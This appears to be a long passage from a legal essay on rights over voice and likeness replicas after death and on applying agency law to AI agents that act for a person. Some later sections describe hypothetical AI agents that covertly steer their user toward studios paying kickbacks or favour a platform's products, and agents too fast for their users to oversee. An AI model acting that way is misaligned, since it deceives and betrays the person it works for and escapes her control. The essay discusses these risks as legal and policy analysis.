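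The case is harder when only Ruth has changed. She may have come to find the film's message offensive, or a competitor may have offered her more money. Most people would sympathize more with the moral objection, but a court can't easily tell which reason is real. Under French copyright law, an author who withdraws a published work and later decides to publish it again must first offer it to the original publisher on the original terms. Under a similar rule for replicas, Ruth could withdraw for reasons of conscience but could not take the same permission to a competitor.

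The size of each project also matters, often more than the length of the licence. The audiobook company in offer (b) has a ten-year licence but uses it for many separate books, each of which might take a few weeks to produce. If Ruth could withdraw on 90 days' notice, the company could finish the book it was working on and find another voice for the next one. It would lose the profit it expected from later books, but little of the money it had already spent. The agent service in offer (d) has even less at stake, since it can give Ruth's agent a stock voice the same day. She should be able to withdraw that permission at will.

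A film is a single large project, so a notice period wouldn't help much. Ruth's right to withdraw without paying should end after she has approved the script and before the studio starts expensive work with her voice. After that, she should have to pay capped damages to leave. Once the film is finished, she should not be able to withdraw, which is also Rothman's view.

A game that generates speech during play doesn't fit this scheme, because the clone keeps producing new lines after the studio has finished the game. Ruth could not have approved those lines in advance, yet the players have paid for a game that includes her voice. Studios routinely update games after release, so Ruth could have a continuing right to make the studio block particular subjects in the next update. The character would keep her voice, and existing players would keep the game they bought.

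## Who should control a replica after death?

The person's own instructions are the best guide, and her family should have limited powers if she left none. American law mostly gives control to the heirs and lets them sell it. The NO FAKES bill would stop Ruth Calder from selling the right to her replica during her lifetime, but her heirs could sell it the day after she died.

### A right without a living owner

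It is harder to argue that identity rights are inseparable from the person once that person has died. Rothman found that all the main justifications for the right of publicity rest on the interests of the person whose identity it protects. On that view, the right should end at death, when the person can no longer make choices, earn a living or feel insulted. But Ruth's voice embedding would produce the same voice after her death, and if the right had ended, any company with a copy could use it in advertisements.

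Letting Ruth's daughter inherit the right prevents that. But if nobody can separate Ruth's voice from Ruth while she is alive, it is hard to explain how her daughter comes to own it.

Digital replicas of dead people are no longer rare. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* describes a study of more than 50 cases, from hologram concerts to chatbots for grieving relatives. The replicas were often made without the dead person's consent. According to the California State Assembly, producers used a digital replica in 2019 to cast James Dean in a film 64 years after his death.

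### *Lugosi* and the split among states

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula for Universal under a contract he signed in 1930, and he died in 1956. From 1960, Universal licensed other companies to use the character on their products. His widow and son sued for the profits. Although other actors had also played the Count in Universal's films, the trial judge found that the company had been licensing Lugosi's own face, and held that the right to it had passed to his family.

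Bela Lugosi's heirs lost in *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), where the Supreme Court of California held that the right to exploit a name and likeness is personal and "must be exercised, if at all, by him during his lifetime". An actor may leave his fame unexploited as a matter of taste, or because he can't be bothered, and the judges found it "rather novel" to treat that unused opportunity as his heirs' property. They also asked where inheritance would stop, and whether the remote descendants of historical figures could sue. Lugosi could have assigned the right while alive, but the judges did not think this made it inheritable, because they regarded assignment as one way of exercising the right.

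The decision is consistent, but its result is odd for the actor who refused on grounds of taste. The court respected his refusal as a personal choice but then allowed everyone else to put his face on T-shirts.

The judges invited the legislature to change the rule, and it did so in 1984. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state law, California first protected people for 50 years after death and extended this to 70 years in 1999. The statute also applied retroactively to people who had died since 1915, including Lugosi.

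Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman's *Postmortem Privacy* (2024) found that terms in other states ranged from no protection after death to perpetual protection. Tennessee protects the right for ten years and then for as long as the heirs keep using it. Louisiana's 2022 law, which covers digital replicas, protects it for 50 years, according to Bartholomew's *A Right to Be Left Dead* (2024). In 2026 several states considered extending terms of 10 to 20 years to as many as 100, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026). If Ruth died in 2030, a hundred-year right in her voice would last until 2130, when nobody who had known her would be alive to enforce it.

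### Ten years, then five at a time

The federal bill would create a right that continues after a person's death, whether or not the person was famous. In the U.S. Senate substitute, the ban on sale, the explicit protection from creditors and the ten-year cap on licences all end when the person dies. In 2006 a judge refused to give the Goldmans O.J. Simpson's publicity rights, and Simpson died in 2024 with most of their judgment against him unpaid. Under the bill, his replica right would belong to his estate or heirs, and the Goldmans could try to obtain it.

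The bill's wording may also leave a loophole in its ban on transferring the right during a person's lifetime. The bill lists a dead person's "assignees" among those who can transfer the right. A company could pay Ruth now for a contract that makes it her assignee when she dies, and argue that she transferred no right while she was alive. A court might rule that she made the assignment during her life, but Congress could remove the doubt by voiding such contracts.

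The right lasts ten years after death, and the holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years. Suppose Ruth dies on 1 March 2030 and leaves the right to her daughter Hannah. Hannah keeps it until March 2040 without doing anything. To renew it, she needs "active and authorized public use" of Ruth's voice or likeness during the last two years of the term. In those two years she must also file a notice with the Copyright Office, stating under penalty of perjury that the use took place.

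| Term | Right lasts until | When Hannah needs public use and a notice |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years | March 2040 | Not required |
| First renewal | March 2045 | March 2038 to March 2040 |
| Second renewal | March 2050 | March 2043 to March 2045 |
| Third renewal | March 2055 | March 2048 to March 2050 |
| Twelfth and last renewal | March 2100 | March 2093 to March 2095 |

Hannah may find this easy because, under the substitute, a recording or film still on sale counts as public use if the person is readily identifiable in it. Ruth's old audiobooks are enough, so Hannah never has to license a clone. But suppose the publisher withdraws the last audiobook in 2046, after Hannah has renewed the right until 2050. If she authorises no other public use between March 2048 and March 2050, the right ends, and under federal law anyone can then publish a replica of Ruth.

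The bill also covers people who are already dead. If someone died at least ten years before enactment, the holder of the right must register within 90 days of the act taking effect and show public use in the two years before enactment. Elvis Presley's heirs could keep his right until 2047, but Lugosi's heirs could not keep his because 70 years have now passed since his death.

### California and Spain

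California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, does not require continuing use. Rothman (2024) explained in *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* that the older statute covered only merchandise and advertising. A studio could therefore put a dead actor in a new film without asking anyone. The new law requires consent for replicas in films, programmes and sound recordings, with exceptions for news, satire, biography and similar uses. Anyone who breaks it owes at least $10,000, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California AB 1836*, 2024).

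California's right lasts 70 years after death and is freely transferable. It protects only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death. Ruth might qualify, but a schoolteacher whose family wants to stop a stranger from cloning her probably would not. The act also upholds assignments made during the person's life, so if Ruth accepted offer (a), the permanent assignment, the audio company would keep the rights to her voice for 70 years after her death.

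If Ruth leaves no will, the right passes to her husband and descendants, and those who together own more than half of it decide for everyone. If only two children survive her, each would own half, so either could block a licence. If only three children survive her, two could license a replica over the third's objection.

The federal bill would leave AB 1836 in force. If Ruth's identity had commercial value, her voice would therefore stay protected in California until 2100, even after Hannah's federal right lapsed in 2050. The bill would probably override the longer terms that states proposed in 2026, at least for films and other expressive works.

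Spain's inalienable image right ends at death. Kanatá explains in *Digital replicas of the dead* that whoever the will names, or a close relative or the state if it names no one, can still sue, but only if a use threatens the dead person's dignity or memory. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court rejected a claim by the Dalí Foundation because the painter's will had not named it for this role and its complaint was only about money. Relatives therefore have no replica right to sell, and a car advertisement can feature a dead actor without anyone's permission if it does not threaten the actor's dignity or memory.

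### How the law pushes heirs to sell

Suppose a schoolteacher hated publicity all her life, published nothing, and left everything to her son. For ten years after her death, the federal bill lets him refuse every request for a replica of her. She left no films or audiobooks that would count as use, so to keep the power to refuse after that, he must give up some of her privacy by putting her voice or face before the public.

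A renewal rule has a sensible purpose, since filmmakers should not have to search for the heirs of someone whose family lost interest decades ago. The bill's public directory would help them. But Congress could achieve this by letting the son file a notice that he wants the right to remain unused. Requiring proof of use adds little except pressure on him to publish.

Estate tax can add to that pressure, as the law professor Ray Madoff argued in 1998. Allen and Rothman explain that if the right is inheritable property, tax officials value it at its "highest and best use", meaning its most profitable use. Suppose an actor dies in 2026 with $15 million in savings and property, and officials value her publicity right at another $10 million. The federal tax exempts the first $15 million and takes 40% of the rest, so the right adds $4 million to the bill. Her heirs can pay that from the proceeds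 of licensing her replica, but if they refuse to license it, they owe the same tax and must find the money elsewhere.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has treated a private diary in the same way. The novelist Jacqueline Susann asked for hers to be destroyed after her death, and her executor did so. The IRS valued the destroyed diary and taxed the estate on that value.

Few families will face this problem because the exemption is so large. The courts also haven't settled whether the estate tax covers publicity rights, though the IRS assumes it does. Valuing the right is guesswork too. In 2021 the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's at about $4 million, after the IRS had argued for about $161 million. But an heir who wants to honour a star's wish for privacy can't safely ignore a potentially large tax bill while the courts decide.

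### Rights for the living

*Postmortem Privacy* defends a right that applies after death mainly by appealing to the interests of living people, without claiming that the dead can be harmed. Ruth, for example, cares now about what companies will do with her voice after she dies, and her family and friends will need to grieve without hearing it in mattress advertisements. Allen and Rothman add that society has an interest in treating the dead with respect.

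This approach also explains how Hannah can have some control even if Ruth's right is inseparable from Ruth. Rothman now thinks that the right over a dead person's identity arises at death. Hannah would hold this new right rather than inherit Ruth's, and it would exist for different reasons and could have different limits. Since Ruth never owned it, it would not be part of her taxable estate.

If courts ignored promises made to people like Ruth once they died, living people would soon learn that they couldn't rely on their own instructions being followed. The law enforces wills partly to prevent this. This reason applies even if, as a sceptic could argue, breaking a promise to Ruth no longer harms her because her peace of mind ended when she died.

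If the aim is to protect these interests, control should not go automatically to whoever stands to profit. Bettie Page, a pin-up model of the 1950s, left public life for religious work and later tried to stop the sale of her old bondage films. An unrelated company now owns the rights to her identity and uses them to market sex toys. Relatives can also be poor representatives. Prince died without a will, and siblings he was not close to have managed his music in ways he had opposed. Martin Luther King's estate, then largely under his sons' control, licensed one of his sermons for a truck advertisement, and his daughter Bernice objected.

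Allen and Rothman would let people record their wishes in a kind of living will for their identity, and would put those wishes ahead of the heirs' wish to make money. If a person left nothing in writing, a court could ask the heirs for clear and convincing evidence of what she would have wanted. Only people she chose or her legal heirs, not companies, could hold the right. Commercial control would last at most 10 or 20 years, but relatives who kept her identity off the market might have longer. By contrast, the federal bill extends the right only for heirs who can show public use.

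Allen and Rothman's argument about who should decide is persuasive, but it is less convincing in treating the family's income as a weak reason for the right. If Ruth dies at fifty and leaves a child of twelve, fees from her clone could replace part of her wages, and she may well have wanted that. Allen and Rothman would allow it if she had said so, so the rule for people who left no instructions is very important.

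### What the public thinks

In August 2023, researchers ran a survey experiment with 222 American adults from an online panel. Participants read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a virtual android from her messages, recordings and pictures. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, first without knowing what Catherine wanted. The researchers then told a random half that she had agreed to this while alive, and the others that she had objected.

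| What participants knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Catherine's wishes | 11% |
| Her wishes unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had objected | 3% |

Catherine's own wishes made a difference of about two points on the scale, after the researchers adjusted for age, religion and other factors. Her parents' agreement helped much less. When participants imagined themselves in her place, 28% would have agreed to their own revival and 59% would have refused. As parents of a dead child, only 17% would have agreed to the child's revival.

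These answers support a rule that forbids replicas unless the person agreed. Many people never record their wishes, because it takes time and means thinking about death. If 100 people with these views died without leaving instructions, a law that allows replicas by default would go against the wishes of 59 of them, while a law that forbids replicas by default would go against the wishes of 28.

The experiment was small, and it excluded the roughly one in three people who failed a comprehension question. It also tested only one story, in which friends rather than family wanted the replica. Participants might have been kinder to a widower who wanted to hear his wife's voice.

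*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* reports a nationwide survey in which respondents broadly supported educational uses and memorials under family control, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. It proposes that probate courts, which handle estates, presume that families may make memorial and educational replicas and that all other uses need the person's explicit consent. That presumption would count against some sympathetic projects, such as a 2024 gun control campaign that used AI to recreate the voices of children killed in shootings.

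### Four rules and three cases

The choice is between four basic rules, which give very different results when a studio wants to cast a dead actor, when a daughter wants a private chatbot of her late mother, and when someone forbade any replica of herself before she died.

| Rule | A studio casts a dead actor | A daughter makes a private chatbot | The person forbade any replica |
|---|---|---|---|
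| The right ends at death | Allowed | Allowed, but strangers can make one too | Her ban has no effect |
| Heirs own the right | The owner decides, even if it is a company | The owner decides | The owner can ignore her, unless a trust or will prevents it |
| Heirs may only object | Allowed unless it is degrading | Allowed unless it is degrading | A respectful replica is still allowed |
| Recorded wishes bind everyone | Allowed only as far as she agreed | Allowed only as far as she agreed | Nobody may make one |

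Ending the right at death gives the most freedom to artists and historians, but it lets companies use replicas of the newly dead in advertisements while their families are grieving. The rule works better for people who died long ago. James Dean's career is now part of history, and a new film with his replica is unlikely to hurt anyone who knew him. Viewers could still mistake the replica for a real performance, but a label would prevent that. Kanatá notes that New York already lets producers use some misleading replicas of the dead if they add a clear disclaimer.

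Ownership by heirs gives studios someone to negotiate with and gives families an income. With good legal planning, it can also protect a person who wants no replica. Robin Williams's estate plan restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death. But few people have a plan like that, and without one the rights to a person's likeness can end up with a company, as Bettie Page's did.

Under the Spanish rule, heirs may only object to a replica, so companies can't buy up the rights to dead celebrities' replicas. Its weakness is that the objection depends on whether the replica is insulting, when the person may have objected to being copied at all. According to Allen and Rothman, Germany gives heirs more, protecting commercial interests for up to ten years after death and dignity for up to thirty.

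Of the four rules, only the one that makes recorded wishes binding on everyone reliably protects a person who forbade replicas. It also reduces the pressure from estate tax, because a legal ban on every commercial replica leaves much less for the tax authority to value. But the rule needs an end date and exceptions for news, satire and biography. Without those exceptions, a politician could ban satirists from imitating him after his death. Germany protects a dead person's dignity for thirty years, and the same limit here would cover most of the period in which close relatives are still alive.

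It also needs a default for people who leave no instructions. The surveys support letting the family make a private memorial and barring commercial revivals for about twenty years unless there is good evidence that the person would have agreed. Ruth's licences could be that evidence. If she spent years licensing her clone for audiobooks, a court could let Hannah keep licensing it for that purpose and keep the fees, but not license it for political advertisements. Hannah should not be able to sell the right itself, since a buyer would have no reason to care what Ruth wanted.

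A chatbot that imitates a dead person is the hardest case to fit into any statute. Suppose Hannah gives a service the messages and voice recordings of her late mother, Ruth, and talks to the resulting chatbot at home. The chatbot could imitate Ruth but could not accept bookings on her behalf, since an agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies. The federal bill would not stop Hannah, because she does not share the chatbot with anyone.

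If Ruth had forbidden any replica, Hannah would be acting against her mother's wishes, though in private and out of grief. Suing her would be cruel, and hardly anyone would have a reason to do it. But a company that sells such chatbots profits from them and could ask for proof of consent before building one, so Ruth's ban should bind the company even if nobody enforces it against Hannah.

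## Does the case for inalienability extend to an AI agent that acts for a person?

The case for inalienability extends to a person's power to dismiss her AI agent, but not to most of the agent itself. American agency law stops people from permanently giving up control over a human agent, and the reasons apply at least as strongly to software. A person can sell the general model behind her agent, and many of the records it works with, without losing control of her identity. It is harder to decide whether she should be able to sell the stored material that captures how she makes decisions, especially when a company or a former employer holds it.

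### Authority that the principal can take back

In an agency relationship, one person (the agent) agrees to act for another (the principal) and under her control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, the principal can revoke the agent's authority at any time by telling him so, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them.

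Suppose Ruth Calder hires a human talent agent for three years, promises not to dismiss him early, and dismisses him after one year. Once he has notice, he has no authority to accept work for her, whatever the contract says. Ruth cannot give up her power to end his authority, but he may still be able to sue her for the commission he lost. In *Noniakovich v. Union Trust Co*, the Arkansas Supreme Court quoted a treatise that distinguishes the power to revoke an agent's authority from the right to revoke it, and explains that "the law compels no man to employ another against his will".

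Even after Ruth dismisses her agent, clients who have dealt with him for years may reasonably believe that he still represents her, and his agreements with them can bind her until they have reason to know that he no longer does. The same problem would arise if she cancelled an AI agent that had been answering her clients' calls, so she would need to tell the clients as well as the service.

An agent's authority also ends when the principal dies, but only once the agent has notice of the death. A human agent would probably hear from the family. An AI agent might keep accepting bookings for weeks, and clients who also didn't know of the death could try to hold Ruth's estate to those bookings. A service could reduce this risk by pausing the agent whenever its user has been silent for, say, two weeks.

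### Powers that survive a change of mind

An agent's authority normally ends if the principal permanently loses the capacity to make decisions, which is when she may need help most. A durable power of attorney is a written document that lets the agent's authority continue, or begin, after that point. Ruth can cancel it while she is well, but once she loses capacity she can no longer supervise anyone. She should therefore name a person she trusts, who could use an AI agent for routine tasks and switch it off if it made mistakes.

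A power given as security is different because it exists for the benefit of someone other than the principal. For example, a mortgage may let the lender sell the house after a default. The borrower can't cancel that power just because she changes her mind. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it also survives her incapacity but ends when she pays the debt.

Courts used to define this exception more narrowly. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that a lender's power to sell a borrower's interest in two ships ended when the borrower died, because the lender had never owned any part of the ships. *McKellop v. DeWitz*, an Oklahoma case, likewise required the agent to have an interest in the property itself and not just in the proceeds. The Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) still uses the older phrase, a power "coupled with an interest".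 Under the modern rule, the power may secure any separate duty, such as repayment of a loan.

An AI agent service that takes a 10% commission on Ruth's bookings could not use this exception to stop her from removing it, because the court in *Noniakovich* held that a commission is not enough. But if Ruth had also sold the service a share of her replica right, it would own part of what it was licensing for her, and it could argue that she could no longer revoke its authority to license her voice. A ban on assigning the replica right would defeat that argument, so making the right inalienable also helps keep the agent under her control.

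### Why the law treats software as a tool

These rules do not apply directly to an AI agent, because an agent in law has to be a person. The Restatement's official commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the commentary qualifies its position with the words "at present", cites only one article in support, and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. In a 2011 book, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as a program becomes more autonomous.

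Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar, has a good answer to them. A principal generally isn't liable when an agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, because the agent is then responsible. But software has no money and nobody can sue it, so treating it as a legal agent could release the user from liability and leave nobody to compensate the victim.

Electronic-transactions law treats a program's acts as its user's own. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and a federal statute covers much of the same ground. The model law uses the term "electronic agent" only for an automated tool. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, as provided in Maine's version of the act (Maine Legislature, *Automated transaction*).

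Treating an AI agent as a tool is convenient until it makes a mistake. Suppose Ruth tells her agent never to accept less than $250 an hour, and it accepts 40 hours at $25. If a human agent had done this and the client knew about the limit, there would be no contract. With software, the client can argue that Ruth herself accepted the rate. She might escape the contract if the mistake was so obvious that the client must have noticed it. Otherwise she earns $9,000 less than she would have at her minimum rate, and the AI service's terms probably limit how much she can recover from the provider.

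The model act does protect an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct it. The parties cannot contract out of that protection. It would help Ruth's clients and not Ruth, but it shows that lawmakers have been willing to bar people from waiving rights against automated systems.

### Should people be able to give up the power to dismiss an AI agent?

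If Ruth's AI agent is only a tool, her power to stop it depends on her contract with the company that runs it. That contract could require a year's notice or keep the agent running until she has paid a debt. A statute should give her an unwaivable right to stop the agent at any time.

People usually control human agents by paying them for good work, watching what they do and penalising them for misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents. Money may not change how a program pursues a goal, a person may be unable to follow thousands of rapid actions, and nobody knows how to fine or shame software. If they do fail, the user's main remaining control is the power to switch the agent off. Because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before she notices, she also needs limits that apply in advance, such as a spending cap.

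This right would do the service little harm. Ruth might still owe the remaining months' fees, and the company would not have to abandon a half-finished film. The people most likely to object are outsiders who relied on the agent staying in place.

Suppose Ruth's agent, on her instructions, takes out an interest-free loan of $6,000 to pay a dental bill and gives the lender standing permission to withdraw $500 a month from her bank account. After four months she dismisses the agent. She still owes $4,000, because revoking the agent's authority doesn't undo a contract it has already made.

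The lender's permission probably survives too. Ruth gave it in return for the loan and to secure repayment, so it looks like a power given as security, and dismissing the agent doesn't cancel it. That may surprise her, so a right to dismiss an AI agent should come with a duty on the service to list every permission the agent has given to others.

A more aggressive lender might insist that Ruth keep the AI agent itself until she repays the loan. The American Law Institute's rules allow a power to be held for a third party's benefit, so the lender could argue that the agent's authority also secures the loan. But the agent can also read her email, quote her rates and speak in her voice, and the lender needs none of that to collect $500 a month. The law can let Ruth dismiss the agent while the lender keeps a separate, narrow power over one account.

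Even that narrow power is weaker than agency law suggests. Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer can stop a recurring withdrawal by telling her bank at least three business days in advance. Lenders cannot make such withdrawals a condition of most consumer loans, and no agreement can waive these rights. The consumer still owes the debt, and the lender can sue for it. Lenders still offer consumer credit under these rules, which suggests that they can accept revocable access. The Act covers only personal accounts, so Ruth would lose this protection if she used a business account for her narration work.

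Some people might object to an inalienable right to dismiss an AI agent because they want to be bound by it. A compulsive gambler, for example, might want an agent that blocks payments to casinos and that he can't dismiss when he feels the urge to gamble. An unwaivable right to dismiss it immediately would defeat his plan. Lawmakers could let him choose a short delay, perhaps three days, or name a friend who must confirm the dismissal. Such a limit would protect him from an impulse without giving a company permanent control.

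### Does the user's permission get an agent onto a website?

The power to appoint an agent is worth less if websites can refuse to deal with it. The leading American case on whether they can is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them for analysis. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its own income from advertising and upselling by suppressing the product.

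Amazon won a court order against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that logged in to Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. She concluded that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The federal appeals court for the western states suspended her order while it considered the case.

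That court set the order aside on 4 August, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

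The victory is narrow, because the ruling concerns only a preliminary order and the meaning of "access" in two anti-hacking statutes. It also depends on the user's own computer having contacted Amazon. An agent that works overnight from a company's servers, as Ruth's service in offer (d) might, looks more like Power Ventures. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does for its users, and to treat it as the responsible party if it does too much.

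The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service, and Amazon has turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, with a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). So a user's permission currently protects the maker of an agent like Comet from one kind of claim, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the agent access.

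Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. These complaints are reasonable if true, and a rule about identification and security would deal with both. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised product pages is much weaker, because a customer may want an agent in order to avoid those pages.

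None of this makes a good case for an inalienable right to bring an AI agent anywhere. Under agency law, a shopkeeper can insist on dealing with the customer in person. A right to dismiss an agent mostly affects the company that Ruth hired, but a right to bring one anywhere would burden every small website, including those that never agreed to serve software. The argument for forcing Amazon to admit agents depends on Amazon's size and power over sellers, so it belongs to competition law.

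### Which parts are tools, and which are part of the person?

If an AI agent is a tool, its user can presumably sell it. Jurcys and colleagues instead describe personal replicas as digital extensions of human identity that affect dignity and autonomy as well as money. They think private law needs support from technical design, including systems that keep data private by default and give each person "dominion" over her own data. That is a sound approach to unwanted use. But dominion ordinarily includes the power to sell, so it does not settle what Ruth should be able to give up.

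Each description fits some parts of the agent better than others.

| Part | What it is in Ruth's agent | What it most resembles | Should she be able to sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A general language model that serves many other people | A tool | Yes, if she owns a copy |
| Memory | Notes on clients, rates and past jobs | Business records | Yes, but she must keep access herself |
| Learned preferences | Which jobs she refuses and how low she will go on price | Partly records, partly identity | Only for a stated purpose and a short time |
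| Credentials | Passwords and access tokens | Keys to other people's systems | No |
| Persona | Her name, cloned voice and way of writing | Identity | No, but she can license it |

The base model is the easy case because it contained no information about Ruth before she signed up, and a buyer would learn nothing about her from a copy of it.

An agent's memory is more personal, but people have long sold similar material. A dentist who retires can usually sell the practice along with its patient records, subject to privacy rules. Ruth should similarly be able to sell her notes on audiobook clients if she leaves the business. Her clients also have an interest in what the notes contain, so confidentiality may limit the sale.

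The preferences Ruth's agent has learned are a harder case because they can be used against her. Suppose she asks for $300 an hour, but the agent has recorded that she accepts $180 whenever she has an overdue bill. A studio that bought this record could offer $180 and wait for her to accept. She would lose $2,400 on a 20-hour job, and the record would weaken her position in every later negotiation with that studio. This resembles the continuing power that makes a permanent sale of her voice objectionable. But preferences go out of date, so a short limit on use would prevent most of the harm.

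Under agency law, a human agent must not use the principal's confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's. The principal can consent to an exception, but only after the agent has disclosed the important facts, and only for a specific act or a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect. The American Law Institute's version of this rule thus rules out blanket permission to be disloyal, much as the NO FAKES bill rules out vague replica licences. Lawmakers could apply the same test to companies that run AI agents.

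Ruth's credentials are valuable mainly for the access they provide. Someone who buys her bank password can act as Ruth, and the bank may not be able to tell the difference. Ruth has then sold her authority without supervising its use, and her ordinary power to revoke it would be useless if the buyer changed the password. Access tokens are safer because a bank can limit what each one permits and cancel it separately.

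If Ruth had invented a persona, such as a cheerful assistant called Max with a stock voice, she could sell it as she could sell a cartoon character. Selling her own persona is different, because clients would attribute its words to her.

Selling an agent's parts together is worse than selling them one at a time, because a buyer who has Ruth's client notes, preferences, accounts and voice has a working substitute for her. A court that examined each file separately could miss this, so when someone sells a working agent that presents itself as a particular person, the law should treat the sale as a transfer of that person's identity.

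### Whose interests does the agent serve?

Ruth can keep all these rights and still have an agent that works for somebody else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. Online platforms are go-betweens that take a cut from the people they connect. The paper calls an agent controlled by such a company a platform agent. It could favour the company's products or those of its advertisers, and users would be less likely to notice because they would no longer look at the alternatives themselves.

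They expect the most successful early agents to be of this kind, since large platforms already have the users, data and money. They would prefer an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on her own device or on private rented computers. To make this possible, they want publicly supported AI models, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting such agents out.

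*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies a related gap. Computer scientists have worked hard on making an agent do what its user asked and no more, but have focused less on loyalty and on outsiders who deal with the agent. Suppose a studio pays Ruth's agent service $50 for every booking the agent sends its way. The agent could obey all her instructions about dates and rates and still steer her towards that studio. A human agent who took such payments without her consent would break his duty to her.

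*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) proposes as a remedy an agent that is "fully owned and controlled by the user" and acts as her fiduciary, with a legal duty of loyalty to her. These requirements fit together poorly because a fiduciary is a person or company that owes duties, whereas an agent the user owns is property that she can sell and that owes her nothing. It would be better to place the duty of loyalty on the company that supplies the software and let the user replace the software whenever she likes.

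Loyal agents are also difficult to build. Kapoor and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet know how to make an AI system loyal, and that a company might later turn an agent advocate into a platform agent. They also accept that many people may prefer the platforms' versions for their convenience. Kolt, writing alone, adds that agents should respect the interests of society as well as those of their users, which is hard to reconcile with an advocate that acts only for its user. The law should not encourage the kind of loyalty that would lead Ruth's agent to deceive her clients for her benefit.

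### Taking the memory to another provider

Because no promise of loyalty is fully reliable, it is important that users can leave a personal agent. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this will be harder than leaving a website, because the agent may have spent years learning about its user. They want governments to explore applying existing data portability rules, which give people the right to take their data elsewhere, to AI agents from the start.

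Ruth can dismiss her agent whenever she likes, but switching to a new one could be expensive. Suppose her current agent saves her five hours a week, while a new one that has no information about her saves two at first. If the new agent improves steadily and catches up after 26 weeks, she loses an average of one and a half hours a week during that time, or 39 hours in total. If her time is worth $100 an hour, switching costs her $3,900. Her provider can raise its fees or accept payments from studios, and she has no financial reason to leave as long as the harm to her stays below that amount.

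If she could take the memory with her, she would avoid most of that loss. How much she avoids depends on how the service stores what it has learned about her. Another company's agent can use plain-text notes directly, but it usually can't use preferences stored as adjustments to a model's parameters, because those adjustments work only with the model they were made for. A useful right would therefore require the service to supply both the raw files and a readable description of what it has inferred about her.

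European law is more limited. The GDPR lets people obtain, in a common machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this to include records of a person's activity, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. Ruth could get her old messages but perhaps not the provider's conclusion that she turns down crime novels, which would save the new agent time.

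The service could fairly object that its method of learning about Ruth is valuable and that competitors would benefit from the results. But it can hand over its conclusions without revealing the method, as a doctor can send a diagnosis to another doctor. Security is a more serious concern. A thief who obtained the exported files would learn a great deal about Ruth and her clients, and a controlling partner could pressure her into requesting them. The service should check her identity carefully and send the files directly to the new provider where possible.

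The right should be unwaivable, because almost everyone would otherwise lose it by accepting standard terms. It also has to include deletion, because a provider that gives Ruth a copy but keeps the original still has a detailed record of her weaknesses.

### When an employer keeps the copy

An employer may want an agent that imitates a worker and remains in use after she leaves. Suppose Ruth works for five years as a producer at an audiobook publisher. The publisher then uses 40,000 of her emails and chat messages to build an agent that answers narrators in her manner and predicts which manuscripts she would choose, and it keeps the agent after she resigns.

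Bosher has described software that builds digital twins of employees from this kind of material. There is little public evidence of companies running such twins after the workers have left, so it is too early to tell how common or harmful the practice will be.

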